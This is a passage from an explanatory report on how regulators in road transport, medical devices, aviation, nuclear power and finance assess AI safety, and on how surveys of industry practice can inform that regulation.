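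For evidence about driving, NHTSA relies heavily on the crash reports that companies have had to file since 2021. In May it asked the White House budget office to approve the reporting for another three years, with shorter reports that focus on "safety critical information", according to NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Shorter reports save companies work, but crash reports can't reveal problems that cause no crash. For example, a self-driving car can block a fire engine without hitting anything, and the delay can be fatal. In July the head of NHTSA said that self-driving car companies must quickly address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

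NHTSA is also working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports. It expects to eventually have objective, repeatable tests of driving ability, but its first step is to ask the public how to assess that ability. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance. The planned chapters include safety cases and safety management, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

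#### The proposal for a compulsory safety case

Under the draft of the SELF DRIVE Act that a House committee discussed in January 2026, carmakers would have to write a safety case for any automated driving system and submit it to NHTSA, but they could certify it themselves, according to Smart Cities Dive. The bill would also override state laws on autonomous vehicles and allow cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

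The law firm Sidley sees a legal difficulty with using safety cases in vehicle standards. US law requires these standards to "be stated in objective terms", and Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* says that courts enforce this strictly. A braking standard can give a speed and a maximum stopping distance, so any laboratory should get the same result, but two competent reviewers can disagree about the same safety case.

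Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had "grave concerns" about how much authority the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would give the federal government. If states lost their powers and companies certified their own safety cases, cars would get little outside review before reaching the road. A subcommittee passed the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February, with no later action listed as of June.

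Legislation on autonomous trucks has advanced more easily. In May the House transport committee voted 62 to 2 for a large transport bill that includes a federal framework for autonomous commercial vehicles, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

### The UN rules on automated driving

A United Nations forum in Geneva writes common vehicle rules for its member countries. On 24 June 2026 it adopted the first international rules for fully driverless cars, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. One text, UN Regulation 185, belongs to an agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other, Global Technical Regulation 26, belongs to a separate agreement that includes the United States, and each country has to bring it into its own law.

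Regulation 185 was still a draft after the June vote, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months, so in early December 2026 they had about eight weeks left to object.

The United States does not have to copy the draft global technical regulation. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin the process of adopting all or part of it, and must give its reasons in writing if it finds that it can't. In January, NHTSA asked for comments on whether the draft conflicted with US standards.

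#### What a manufacturer has to show

The January draft requires a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the evidence it asks for:

- The manufacturer needs a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from development through to use on the road. Auditors can inspect it.
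- It submits a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence.
- It has to show that its test methods are credible, whether it uses simulation, a test track or public roads.
- After approval, it monitors its cars and reports critical and significant events.
- Each car records data about how the system performed.

The UN rules rely more on these duties than on fixed tests with a pass mark, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). European Union rules for fully automated vehicles already combine the two, because the EU considered the systems too complex to judge by tests alone. A safety case also has to cover situations outside the published tests, because a developer can tune its software to a list of 50 tests and still have a car that fails in the 51st situation.

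The drawback is that approval depends more on judgement. Even if one country's authority is easily persuaded, its approvals still count in the other countries. The forum is therefore preparing guidance on what evidence to expect. The stated purpose of GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) is to make decisions by manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies more consistent.

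#### Problems found after the vote

By October 2026 the countries were already listing things to fix in the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a UK paper that found requirements with no instructions for assessing them, and assessment instructions that matched no requirement. An authority could therefore approve a car without checking that it meets one of the requirements, because the regulation doesn't explain how to check it.

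Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from recognising the road to deciding how to drive. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's decision or find the cause of a crash. Japan proposed identifying the issues first, then considering special requirements.

The European Commission presented research on warning signs that could be monitored before people get hurt. The researchers used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large study of human drivers. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, where 1 is perfect.

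Because crashes are rare, most flags from a measure with that AUROC would be false alarms. A threshold could catch about 80% of crashes while flagging 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 10,000 ends in a crash, only about one flag in 2,500 would come before a crash. The measure could show that a whole fleet is following too closely after an update, but it would be useless for predicting individual crashes.

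The Netherlands suggested a management system for AI in which the regulator would approve a manufacturer's process for making changes, so the manufacturer would not need new approval for each model update. US law already allows something similar for medical devices.

### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI medical devices before sale, and the evidence it requires depends on the risk. Most take the 510(k) route, in which the company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through De Novo review. The riskiest devices need full approval, usually with clinical trials.

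In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asked developers of AI medical devices to describe the model, where the training and test data came from, and how they kept the two separate. It also asked for results for different groups of patients, evidence that users understand the output, and, where appropriate, a plan for monitoring the device in use.

Requiring a new device to be equivalent to its predicate can still let performance decline gradually. Suppose a predicate finds 90% of collapsed lungs, and reviewers accept a new device that finds 88%. If each later device may be two points worse than the one before it, the fifth new device could find only 80%. A reviewer could refuse to let this happen, but a comparison with one predicate wouldn't reveal the overall decline.

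Some hospital software doesn't go through FDA review because US law exempts certain tools that advise clinicians, as long as the clinician can independently check the reasons for the advice. For those tools, patients depend largely on the hospital's own testing, which varies a lot between hospitals.

After a device goes on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions that may involve it. This reporting works better for a broken pump than for a diagnostic model. If software misses a tumour, the doctor may not learn of the error for two years and may never connect it with the software.

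#### Planning a model's updates in advance

A significant change to a device normally needs a new review, which is awkward for a model that improves with retraining. Congress created a way around this in December 2022. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan, and once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the changes in it without a new submission. The FDA's guidance gives the plan three parts:

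1. The company describes each change it intends to make.
2. It sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, and explains how it will control the risks.

The plan for the X-ray tool that puts suspected collapsed lungs at the front of the queue could allow retraining with images from new scanners, provided that each version finds at least 90% of the 400 collapsed lungs in a test. It couldn't allow the tool to start diagnosing pneumonia, because a plan has to stay within the device's intended use.

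The rules for testing need as much care as the pass mark, because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. A version that really finds only 88% of collapsed lungs has about a 12% chance of passing this test by luck. If the company trains ten such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 70%. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts or requires new test images for the final version.

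#### The evidence behind cleared devices

*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices cleared between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the companies reported only retrospective studies, which use data collected before the study began. The summaries for 93 devices didn't report testing at more than one site. Only 71 summaries gave the number of patients, and the median was 300. In a study of 300 patients, half of them ill, a group that makes up a tenth of the patients would include only about 15 ill people.

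*Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) covered 521 devices and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them, or 43%. Only 22 had been through a randomised trial.

Both studies looked at public information, and the FDA's reviewers see much more than the public summary. Even so, a hospital choosing between two products often can't compare them.

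Recalls give some idea of whether the missing evidence matters. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls. This doesn't prove that better trials would have prevented the problems, because a recall can be a small software correction and companies that look harder for faults may recall more often. Still, testing before release is more likely to find faults that appear within a year than faults that appear later.

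### Learning assurance in aviation

EASA, the European aviation safety agency, certifies aircraft and equipment. It also approves the organisations that design them, so it examines both the product and the way the company works. Its proposed learning assurance extends this to the training of a model. For something like the neural network that recommends cruising altitudes, the main steps are:

1. The company defines the operating domain and turns the system's requirements into requirements for the model.
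2. It specifies and collects the data, shows that the data represent the operating domain, and keeps separate sets for training and testing.
3. It chooses the type of model, the training method and the measures of success, and records why.
4. It trains the model and tests it on data kept out of training.
5. It converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer and tests it again.
6. It checks the data and the learning process independently, then tests the complete system against its requirements.

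EASA draws the development process as a W, rather than the V used for conventional development. The extra strokes come from testing the model twice, once after training and once after conversion. The second test is necessary because conversion can change the model's answers. Engineers often store a network's weights less precisely to save memory, so a weight of 0.1234 may become 0.12. One such change hardly matters, but thousands could change the altitude the model recommends.

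The agency reviews the plans and results as the work proceeds, so it can object to the choice of data before the company spends a year training on it. A US medical reviewer may not see the same flaw until the finished submission, unless the company asked for advice earlier.

#### From general rules to individual domains

EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. They set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and apply to systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that the agency still had to respond to them in September.

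A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. This matters because the consequences of an error can depend on where a model is used. A human inspector may catch runway debris that an airport camera misses, but a pilot has a few seconds to act if a model misses the same debris during landing. The two uses should have different evidence and fallbacks, even if the models are identical.

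In June 2026 EASA also widened the concept paper behind its rules. It now covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. It also covers "advanced automation", where the human user may be elsewhere or absent. The first proposal does not cover such systems, so a company that wants to build one has a guide to the agency's thinking but no finished rules.

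The EU's general law on AI doesn't replace this process. When the European Commission writes aviation rules for AI that serves as a safety component, it has to take into account the general law's requirements for high-risk systems.

### The nuclear tabletop exercise

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors based on a safety analysis report. Its staff read the report, audit supporting documents and send the applicant written questions, called requests for additional information. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, analysed more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications and found that these exchanges dominate the process. He reports in his slides that the review of the NuScale reactor, around 2020, took seven years and cost $500 million. A presidential order now calls for reviews to be completed in 18 months.

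An unfamiliar technology could add many more questions, so the NRC worked through a mock application with two national laboratories to find out what they would be. Argonne wrote a submission for an AI safety application, and Sandia supplied the framework for evaluating it. Vilim, Munson and Dennis presented the results in *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* at an NRC workshop in September 2025.

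#### The system under review

Argonne based its submission on a real test facility that uses liquid sodium, a coolant in some advanced reactors. Impurities in the sodium can block pipes, so part of the flow passes through a cold trap, where the impurities solidify and stay behind. The AI monitors this purification system and diagnoses faults.

A physical model, calibrated on earlier data, predicts what the sensors should read. The software then compares these predictions with the actual readings, allowing for uncertainty in both. It treats a difference as a symptom, and a probabilistic program ranks the faults that could explain it, including faults in the sensors.

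The ranking follows Bayes' rule. For two possible faults A and B, and a given symptom:

odds of A against B = (prior odds of A against B) × (chance of the symptom under A / chance of the symptom under B)

Suppose the temperature after the cold trap looks wrong. A blocked trap would cause this symptom 90% of the time, and a faulty sensor 30% of the time. If engineers assume that one trap in 1,000 is blocked on a given day and one sensor in 100 is faulty, the odds of a blocked trap against a faulty sensor are 0.1 × 3, or 0.3 to 1, so the software ranks the sensor first. If the true figure for blocked traps is one in 100, the odds become 3 to 1 and the trap should come first. A wrong assumption made before the plant opened could therefore send the maintenance crew to the wrong part.

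#### Two steps of evaluation

In the first step of Sandia's two-step framework, a reviewer decides whether the submission is ready for review. To judge readiness, the reviewer rates five qualities from level 1, where the applicant has not addressed the subject, to level 4, where the applicant has addressed it comprehensively.

| Quality | Question for the safety evaluation | Level 2 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
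| Performance | How well does the model do its task? | Tests on a broad benchmark | Tests with the end user and good estimates of uncertainty |
| Bias and robustness | Will there be surprises in use? | Some consideration | Continuous testing |
| Transparency | Is the model correct? | Users have a rough idea of how it works | Users have an accurate idea |
| Safety and security | Can someone subvert the model or its infrastructure? | Known weaknesses and basic safeguards | High confidence in its integrity |
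| Usability | Could it lead to unsafe decisions? | Basic | Intuitive, and adapts to the user and task |

In the second step, the safety evaluation, the reviewer examines the same five subjects in depth and asks how each one affects the safety of the whole system. Vilim and colleagues warn that the best-performing model may not give the safest system, as with the robot that had an excellent camera model but too little time to stop.

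#### What the reviewers asked

Vilim and colleagues list 12 typical questions from the mock review. Three concern method, such as how Argonne divided its data for training and testing. Two concern the AI's behaviour, including what happens when someone removes a faulty sensor. The other seven concern deployment:

- How accurate must the system be before it goes into use?
- How can staff check that its estimates of uncertainty are right?
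- Where should the threshold for detecting a fault be?
- How should engineers set the prior probabilities?
- When does the system need recalibrating?
- How does it fit with existing maintenance procedures?
- By what logic does it decide that a sensor is faulty?

Developers can't answer any of these questions with a high test score, and they can easily put them off because the software runs well in the laboratory without answers. The three researchers concluded that applicants should address deployment during research and development, and that reviewers should pay close attention to it. They also suggested using the readiness criteria as a checklist and sharing them with applicants in advance.

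The exercise did not establish how accurate the AI needs to be. Vilim and colleagues say the required accuracy should be based on the AI's effect on plant safety, and leave this to future work. The car industry has the same problem deriving an error rate for the model from an acceptable risk for the vehicle.

The results warrant caution because they come from one mock application, by a laboratory with no product to sell and no reason to hide a weakness. The AI was also unusually easy to review because it relies on a physical model and lists its possible faults. A neural network trained on plant data would probably raise harder questions about transparency, but a reviewer would still have to ask the seven questions about deployment, or versions of them.

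### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies most of its safety duties to "high-risk" systems. These are systems for listed uses, such as credit scoring, recruitment and the safety of critical infrastructure, and AI in products that need an outside assessment under existing product law, including many medical devices.

A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation and keep automatic logs. It must give users clear instructions and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must be suitably accurate, robust and secure against attack. The provider also needs a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the system after sale. It must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

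The provider goes through a conformity assessment before sale. For most of the listed uses, it checks its own work and signs a declaration, so a system can be classed as high-risk without anyone outside the company having looked at the evidence. For products such as medical devices, an outside organisation called a notified body checks the AI requirements as part of its ordinary assessment.

#### New dates and an exception for machinery

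Companies don't have to do most of this yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements six days before the first of them would have applied.

| Type of system | Previous date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
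| AI in machinery | 2 August 2027 | Separate requirements by 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, which includes driverless forklifts. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk, data, oversight and incident reporting, and provide a consistent level of protection. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French workplace safety body EUROGIP, describes the change as a preference for sector-specific rules.

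The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component. AI that only provides convenience or improves efficiency doesn't have a safety function. The forklift's person detector has one because its purpose is to prevent injuries, but software that only picks the shortest route doesn't. The routing software could still be a safety component, because the definition also covers components whose failure endangers people, for instance by sending the truck down a staircase.

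#### The case for and against the changes

The EU's main reason for the delay is that the technical standards, national authorities and assessment bodies weren't ready in time. Without a standard, a company has to guess what accuracy an assessor will accept, and it might spend a year on the wrong tests. The EU also wanted to avoid applying two overlapping sets of rules to the same machine.

Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

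Hospitals and banks will keep buying AI during the delay, and surveys have found that many of them don't monitor it well. Product and banking laws still apply, but the AI Act's duties on data and logging would have filled some of the gaps in them.

The exemption for existing products effectively lengthens the delay. A system already on the market by the deadline has to comply only if its design changes significantly, and new copies of the same model are also exempt. If the maker of the X-ray tool sells its first copy on 1 August 2028, it can keep selling that design without meeting the new requirements, while a competitor that starts a day later must meet them all. The rule could also discourage improvements. Retraining the tool to find collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain would make it safer, but might count as a significant change and end the exemption. For systems meant for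 public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

The extra time may also prove short. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring after sale, three months before the first group of companies must comply. For machinery, companies' obligations depend on requirements that the Commission has yet to adopt. The maker of a driverless forklift knows when these should apply and that they should protect people about as well as the AI Act would, but it doesn't yet know what evidence it will have to produce.

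## How findings about industry practice can inform regulation

To write rules for a whole industry, a regulator needs to know not just what is in one company's safety case, but also what other companies do, what they could do and where its existing guidance leaves them unsure how to proceed. Surveys, interviews and document reviews can provide much of this information, but each suits some decisions better than others.

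### Six uses of practice evidence

| Use | What the regulator needs to know | A suitable study |
|---|---|---|
| Learning which methods exist | What the most advanced companies do, and how | Interviews with open questions, and site visits |
| Finding gaps in its guidance | Where companies can't work out what a rule requires | A review of the guidance, then a questionnaire to people who have tried to follow it |
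| Judging feasibility and cost | Hours, money and staff needed, by size of company | A questionnaire to a random sample of each size group, checked against some cost records |
| Deciding where to inspect | Which named companies have weak controls | Compulsory returns that identify the company |
| Choosing standards to recognise | Which standards companies use, and whether their users have fewer failures | A questionnaire matched with test and incident records |
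| Measuring the effect of a rule | Whether companies changed because of it | The same questions to the same companies, before and after |

Published totals are of limited use for planning inspections. The US hospital survey found that independent hospitals test their AI less than hospitals in larger systems do. An inspector could start with independent hospitals, but still wouldn't know which ones to visit.

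Findings about industry practice can help regulators estimate the cost of a new rule. Suppose a rule requires all 100 banks in an industry to keep a list of their AI models, and each list costs £200,000 to make. If a survey finds that 60 of the banks already have one, the rule would cost the industry £8 million instead of £20 million.

A regulator that recognises a standard accepts conformity with it as evidence that a company has met a legal requirement. Wide use of a standard shows that companies can follow it, but they may have chosen it because it is easy to meet. The regulator therefore also needs to know how often those companies' systems fail.

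To measure the effect of a rule, the regulator has to allow for changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose the share of banks that check their models monthly rises from 40% to 70% among banks that a new rule covers, and from 30% to 45% among other banks. The estimated effect is:

(70% − 40%) − (45% − 30%) = 15 percentage points

The estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. It will be too low if banks the rule doesn't cover follow it voluntarily.

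### The UK's model risk principles

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, wants banks to control model risk, which is the danger of losses from wrong or misused models. In *CP6/22* (2022), a consultation paper published that June, the PRA proposed five principles:

1. A bank keeps an inventory of its models and ranks them by risk.
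2. The board oversees model risk and makes a senior manager accountable for it.
3. Developers follow set standards and test their models regularly.
4. People independent of the developers validate each model.
5. The bank has procedures for models that perform badly.

The principles cover every kind of model, and the PRA asked whether they were sufficient for AI. Of the 26 responses it received, 11 addressed that question and broadly agreed that they were. The PRA published the final version in May 2023 with *PS6/23* (2023), and it took effect a year later. It applies only to firms permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold.

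#### Whether a survey led to the principles

The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed financial firms about machine learning in 2022, and the principles followed in 2023. Mackie, in *BoE and PRA respond on AI in financial services*, a law-firm summary, writes that the survey found no particular regulatory barriers but some concerns, and that "as a result" the principles included factors relevant to AI. The dates alone do not show that the survey led to the principles.

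Mackie was summarising a letter to ministers from two deputy governors of the Bank, Breeden and Woods (2026), who don't make that claim. The feedback they describe came from an October 2022 discussion paper seeking views on regulation, not from the survey. They write that this feedback "continues to inform" their approach, then mention the principles without saying that the feedback led to them.

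The dates also count against Mackie's version. The draft principles already covered AI in June 2022, four months before the discussion paper appeared. The PRA gave other reasons for the principles. It had found poor model management in banks' applications to use their own models for capital, in their accounting for expected loan losses, and in its 2018 stress test. For the risks of AI, it cited the February 2022 report of a forum of regulators and industry experts.

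In May 2023 the PRA wrote that it would consider the survey results when deciding on "further policy actions", and it didn't credit the survey with any of its changes to the draft. Knowledge of industry practice did shape the principles, but the documented sources of that knowledge were supervision, expert discussion and firms' comments.

#### The meetings with 21 firms

On 20 and 22 October 2025, 17 months after the principles took effect, the PRA discussed AI with chief risk officers from 21 firms (PRA, 2025). Its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable*, describe problems that a questionnaire could easily have missed. For example, some firms could truthfully have reported that they had a policy of rating every AI model as at least medium complexity, even though their inventories listed AI models as low complexity.

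The PRA also found that firms' policies mostly set no numerical limits for monitoring. It considered current monitoring too infrequent and warned that checks every six months may be too far apart for models that keep adjusting themselves. Suppose a lending model adjusts itself monthly, raising its approval rate by half a percentage point each time. If the bank retests the model only when a single adjustment changes the rate by at least two points, the rate can rise three points in six months without a retest. The PRA suggested tracking the total of such small changes and having an approved fallback model ready.

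The findings can help the PRA decide what guidance to write and what its inspectors should ask, but they can't show how common the problems are because the slides don't give the number of firms with each one. The PRA ended the sessions by asking firms what further guidance they needed.

#### What the 2026 survey adds

In the 2026 survey, only about half of the firms that completed the full version reported ongoing monitoring. This supports the PRA's concern, but it doesn't show whether the principles improved monitoring. The survey included many firms that the principles don't cover, and both the respondents and the questions had changed since 2024. To measure the effect, the regulators could ask the same banks the same questions each time and report separately on those that must follow the principles.

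Firms again received supervisors' findings before the survey results when the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026) earlier in October. It gives examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision, its contacts with industry and its schemes for testing AI. According to Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring.

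### The gap assessment for US nuclear rules

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, began by studying its own documents. In June 2023 it started an assessment of whether its rules could accommodate AI, and the Southwest Research Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, carried out the analysis. The report, published in October 2024, covered the NRC's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply. As NEI Magazine explains, the institute asked three questions about each guide:

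- Could someone use AI for the activities it covers?
- Is the guide flexible enough to allow that?
- Does it give adequate guidance for evaluating the AI?

The institute identified 71 guides with potential gaps and sorted them into eight groups.

| Type of gap | What the guides leave unclear |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | Whether AI may do a task that the guide assumes a person will do |
| Special computations | How to evaluate a calculation made by AI |
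| Testing before operation | What extra tests an AI system needs |
| Control-room conditions | Whether the aim is to protect people or equipment if the plant runs itself |
| Periodic testing and monitoring | Whether AI may carry out routine checks |
| Safety-related software | What AI needs beyond the rules for ordinary software |
| Radiation safety | Whether AI may do work reserved for certified staff |
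| Training and human factors | What operators must learn if AI runs some of the controls |

Periodic testing and monitoring was the largest group. The regulations themselves caused fewer problems, because most specify what must happen without requiring a person to do it. Exceptions include the rules on modelling emergency core cooling, which require physics-based models.

#### The six recommendations and the NRC's response

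Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, lists the institute's six recommendations. The first four are subjects for new guidance:

1. The quality of data for AI
2. Systematic testing and documentation that cover rare events
3. Fail-safe design and the detection of failures in safety systems
4. Testing and documentation of AI's calculations and predictions
5. A study of other federal agencies' work
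6. A pilot programme to evaluate AI that the nuclear industry is likely to use

An NRC working group considered nine ways to respond. It preferred five kinds of document, from a desk guide for staff to a general regulatory guide on AI. Its least preferred options were revising the existing guides one by one, relying on industry AI standards, writing new regulations and changing nothing. The institute had already struggled to get practical guidance from existing AI standards.

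In September 2025 the group recommended that each technical area choose the kind of document that suits it, starting with areas where AI will affect regulated work, such as online monitoring and cybersecurity. The NRC's mock review of an AI safety application comes closest to the recommended pilot, and the agency planned to publish the lessons from the review in a research letter. The group also asked companies whether they would prefer guidance from the NRC or from industry.

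The NRC's web page on AI, last updated on 5 November 2026, describes the existing framework as "generally sufficient" and the assessment as a foundation for future work. It doesn't announce guidance on any of the four recommended subjects. Delay is a problem because, as Dennis observes, both applicants and reviewers struggle to judge whether a submission is complete without guidance. But the NRC could waste effort by writing detailed guidance for uses that no plant wants.

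The institute's method finds places where guidance may be unclear, but not which of them have delayed a real project. A survey of plant operators could help identify those. If, for example, 40 of 50 operators planned to use AI for monitoring within three years and none planned a plant that runs itself, the NRC could write guidance on monitoring first and leave control-room conditions for later.

### Common practice and reasonable practice

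A regulator that knows how most companies evaluate AI safety may be tempted to treat common practice as the standard they should meet.

1. Companies know their systems better than the regulator does.
2. They lose money and reputation when a system fails, so they have a reason to take worthwhile precautions.
3. The precautions that most companies take are therefore probably about right for the risk.
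4. A company that takes those precautions acts reasonably, and a rule that demands more is excessive.

The first step is often true, but the second is weaker, because much of the harm falls on other people. A worker hit by a forklift or a patient with a missed tumour loses far more than the company does. The third step also requires companies to know which precautions work, but there is little evidence of that even for long-established methods of hazard analysis.

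Many banks use software tools such as SHAP and LIME to estimate how much each input contributed to a model's decision. A survey would record how common these tools are, but it would not reveal that they have a serious flaw. According to the PRA, they assume that the inputs are unrelated, which is rarely true of real data. If applicants' incomes and rents rise together, a tool may attribute the effect of income to rent. The PRA concluded that such tools are likely to mislead banks about how their models behave.

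#### The tugboat without a radio

US negligence law does not treat a practice as reasonable just because it is common. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without one.

The judge, Learned Hand, later expressed this reasoning as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

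*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident it would prevent and *L* is the resulting loss. Suppose weekly checks on a bank's fraud model cost $50,000 a year and reduce the yearly chance of a $10 million loss from 2% to 1%. The expected saving is $100,000, so the checks are worthwhile even if nine banks in ten don't make them.

Kierans and colleagues note that US courts often rely on customs and standards, and argue that even voluntary AI standards can therefore carry legal weight. In medical malpractice cases, courts have traditionally judged doctors mainly by what other doctors do. Unlike courts, regulators set requirements before harm occurs, often without good figures for its probability (*P*) or the size of the loss (*L*).

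A whole industry's safety practices can fall short. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that the governance of Japanese nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Formal compliance continued, so a survey of compliance at the time might have looked reassuring.

#### What a survey can justify

Common practice is good evidence that a requirement is feasible. The PRA used such evidence in May 2023, when it replied to seven respondents who had called its proposals for ranking models too prescriptive. It still expected banks to assess how complex their models are, partly because this was already "standard practice in industry", but it let banks choose which factors to consider.

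A precaution can be reasonable even if few companies take it. If a survey finds that only five of 100 banks check their models weekly, then weekly checks are possible for at least some banks. A regulator should find out what the checks cost those five and whether the other 95 differ in ways that matter, such as having fewer staff.

A rule based on what the average company does changes little, because about half of the industry already meets it. The regulator can instead base the requirement on the hazard, and use a survey of industry practice to decide how much time and help companies need to meet it.

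### Findings that go out of date

AI use in UK finance has grown faster than firms planned. In 2022, 58% of responding firms used AI and another 14% planned to within three years, for a total of 72%, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024). By 2024, 75% used AI and another 10% planned to within three years, for a total of 85%. The 2026 survey found that 86% used it. Different firms answered each time, but a regulator that relied on the stated plans would have expected AI use to reach each total about a year later than it did.

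Rules also take time to introduce, and almost two years passed between the PRA's draft principles and the date they took effect. A rule that names a testing method may be obsolete by the time it applies, whereas one that requires a bank to detect a decline in its model's accuracy can remain valid when methods change. The regulator can describe current methods in guidance, which is easier to revise, and run short surveys between the large ones.

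### Large firms and small firms

Small organisations answer surveys less often, as the US hospital survey showed, so the results can overrepresent the practices of large ones. Suppose an industry has 100 large firms, of which 90% monitor their AI, and 900 small firms, of which 20% do. If 80 large and 90 small firms answer, and they are typical of their groups, 53% of respondents will monitor their AI, compared with 27% of all firms in the industry.

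UK figures on AI use also vary with which firms are surveyed. In a government survey from early 2025, 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, compared with 75% in the financial regulators' 2024 survey (*Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*). Some of the gap exists because the two surveys cover different industries. Firm size may also contribute, since large firms across the economy adopted AI at more than twice the rate of small ones.

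Reporting results separately by firm size solves part of the problem, but the regulator also needs enough answers from small firms. It can get them by sending a random sample of small firms a much shorter form and telephoning those that don't reply.

### Firms that shape the rules through their answers

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Surveys and consultations can contribute to it, because the companies that supply the evidence must also follow the resulting rules.

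How companies answer a survey that could inform regulation depends on what they expect regulators to do with it. If they fear punishment, they will exaggerate their precautions. If they expect common practice to become the legal minimum, they may play down their best work to keep that minimum low. A company with an expensive test programme might instead exaggerate how practical it is, so that its competitors have to pay for one too.

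Firms' approval of a regulator's approach is weak evidence that the approach works, because firms would probably welcome flexible rules whether or not those rules protected the public. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three meetings with banks and insurers, and participants at all three supported the PRA's approach to AI (Bank of England, *Summary of AI roundtables*, 2026). Most saw no need yet for detailed AI rules, according to Breeden and Woods. When a committee of MPs accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach, Breeden replied in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that industry had specifically welcomed the PRA's work.

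Some comments from firms are ambiguous. QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services* reports that firms described their risk departments as cautious about AI and suggested that existing ways of managing model risk may not be sustainable as autonomous systems spread. That suggestion could be a request for better checks or for lighter ones.

Consultation can also improve a rule. In the 2022 consultation on the draft principles, firms told the PRA that automatically repeating performance tests on self-adjusting models would take too much computing power and might be impractical for some models. In the final version, published in May 2023, the PRA merged its separate expectation for such models into a broader one about model changes. Two years later, it found that monitoring of AI models was too infrequent. The PRA had still expected firms to control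 small changes that add up, so this doesn't prove that their comments weakened oversight. But a regulator that rewords a requirement after industry objections should check that requirement first in later inspections.

Regulators can reduce the danger by asking for facts, such as how much computing one test takes, separately from preferences. They can check some of those facts against records and publish the responses. They can also consult people with other interests, including customers, workers, insurers and accident researchers.

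### Methods borrowed from another industry

A survey may find a method that works well in one industry but depends on conditions that others lack. For example, a bank can run a new fraud model alongside the old one and compare their errors within months, because fraud is common and customers report it. Nuclear accidents are too rare for a plant to compare two safety systems this way.

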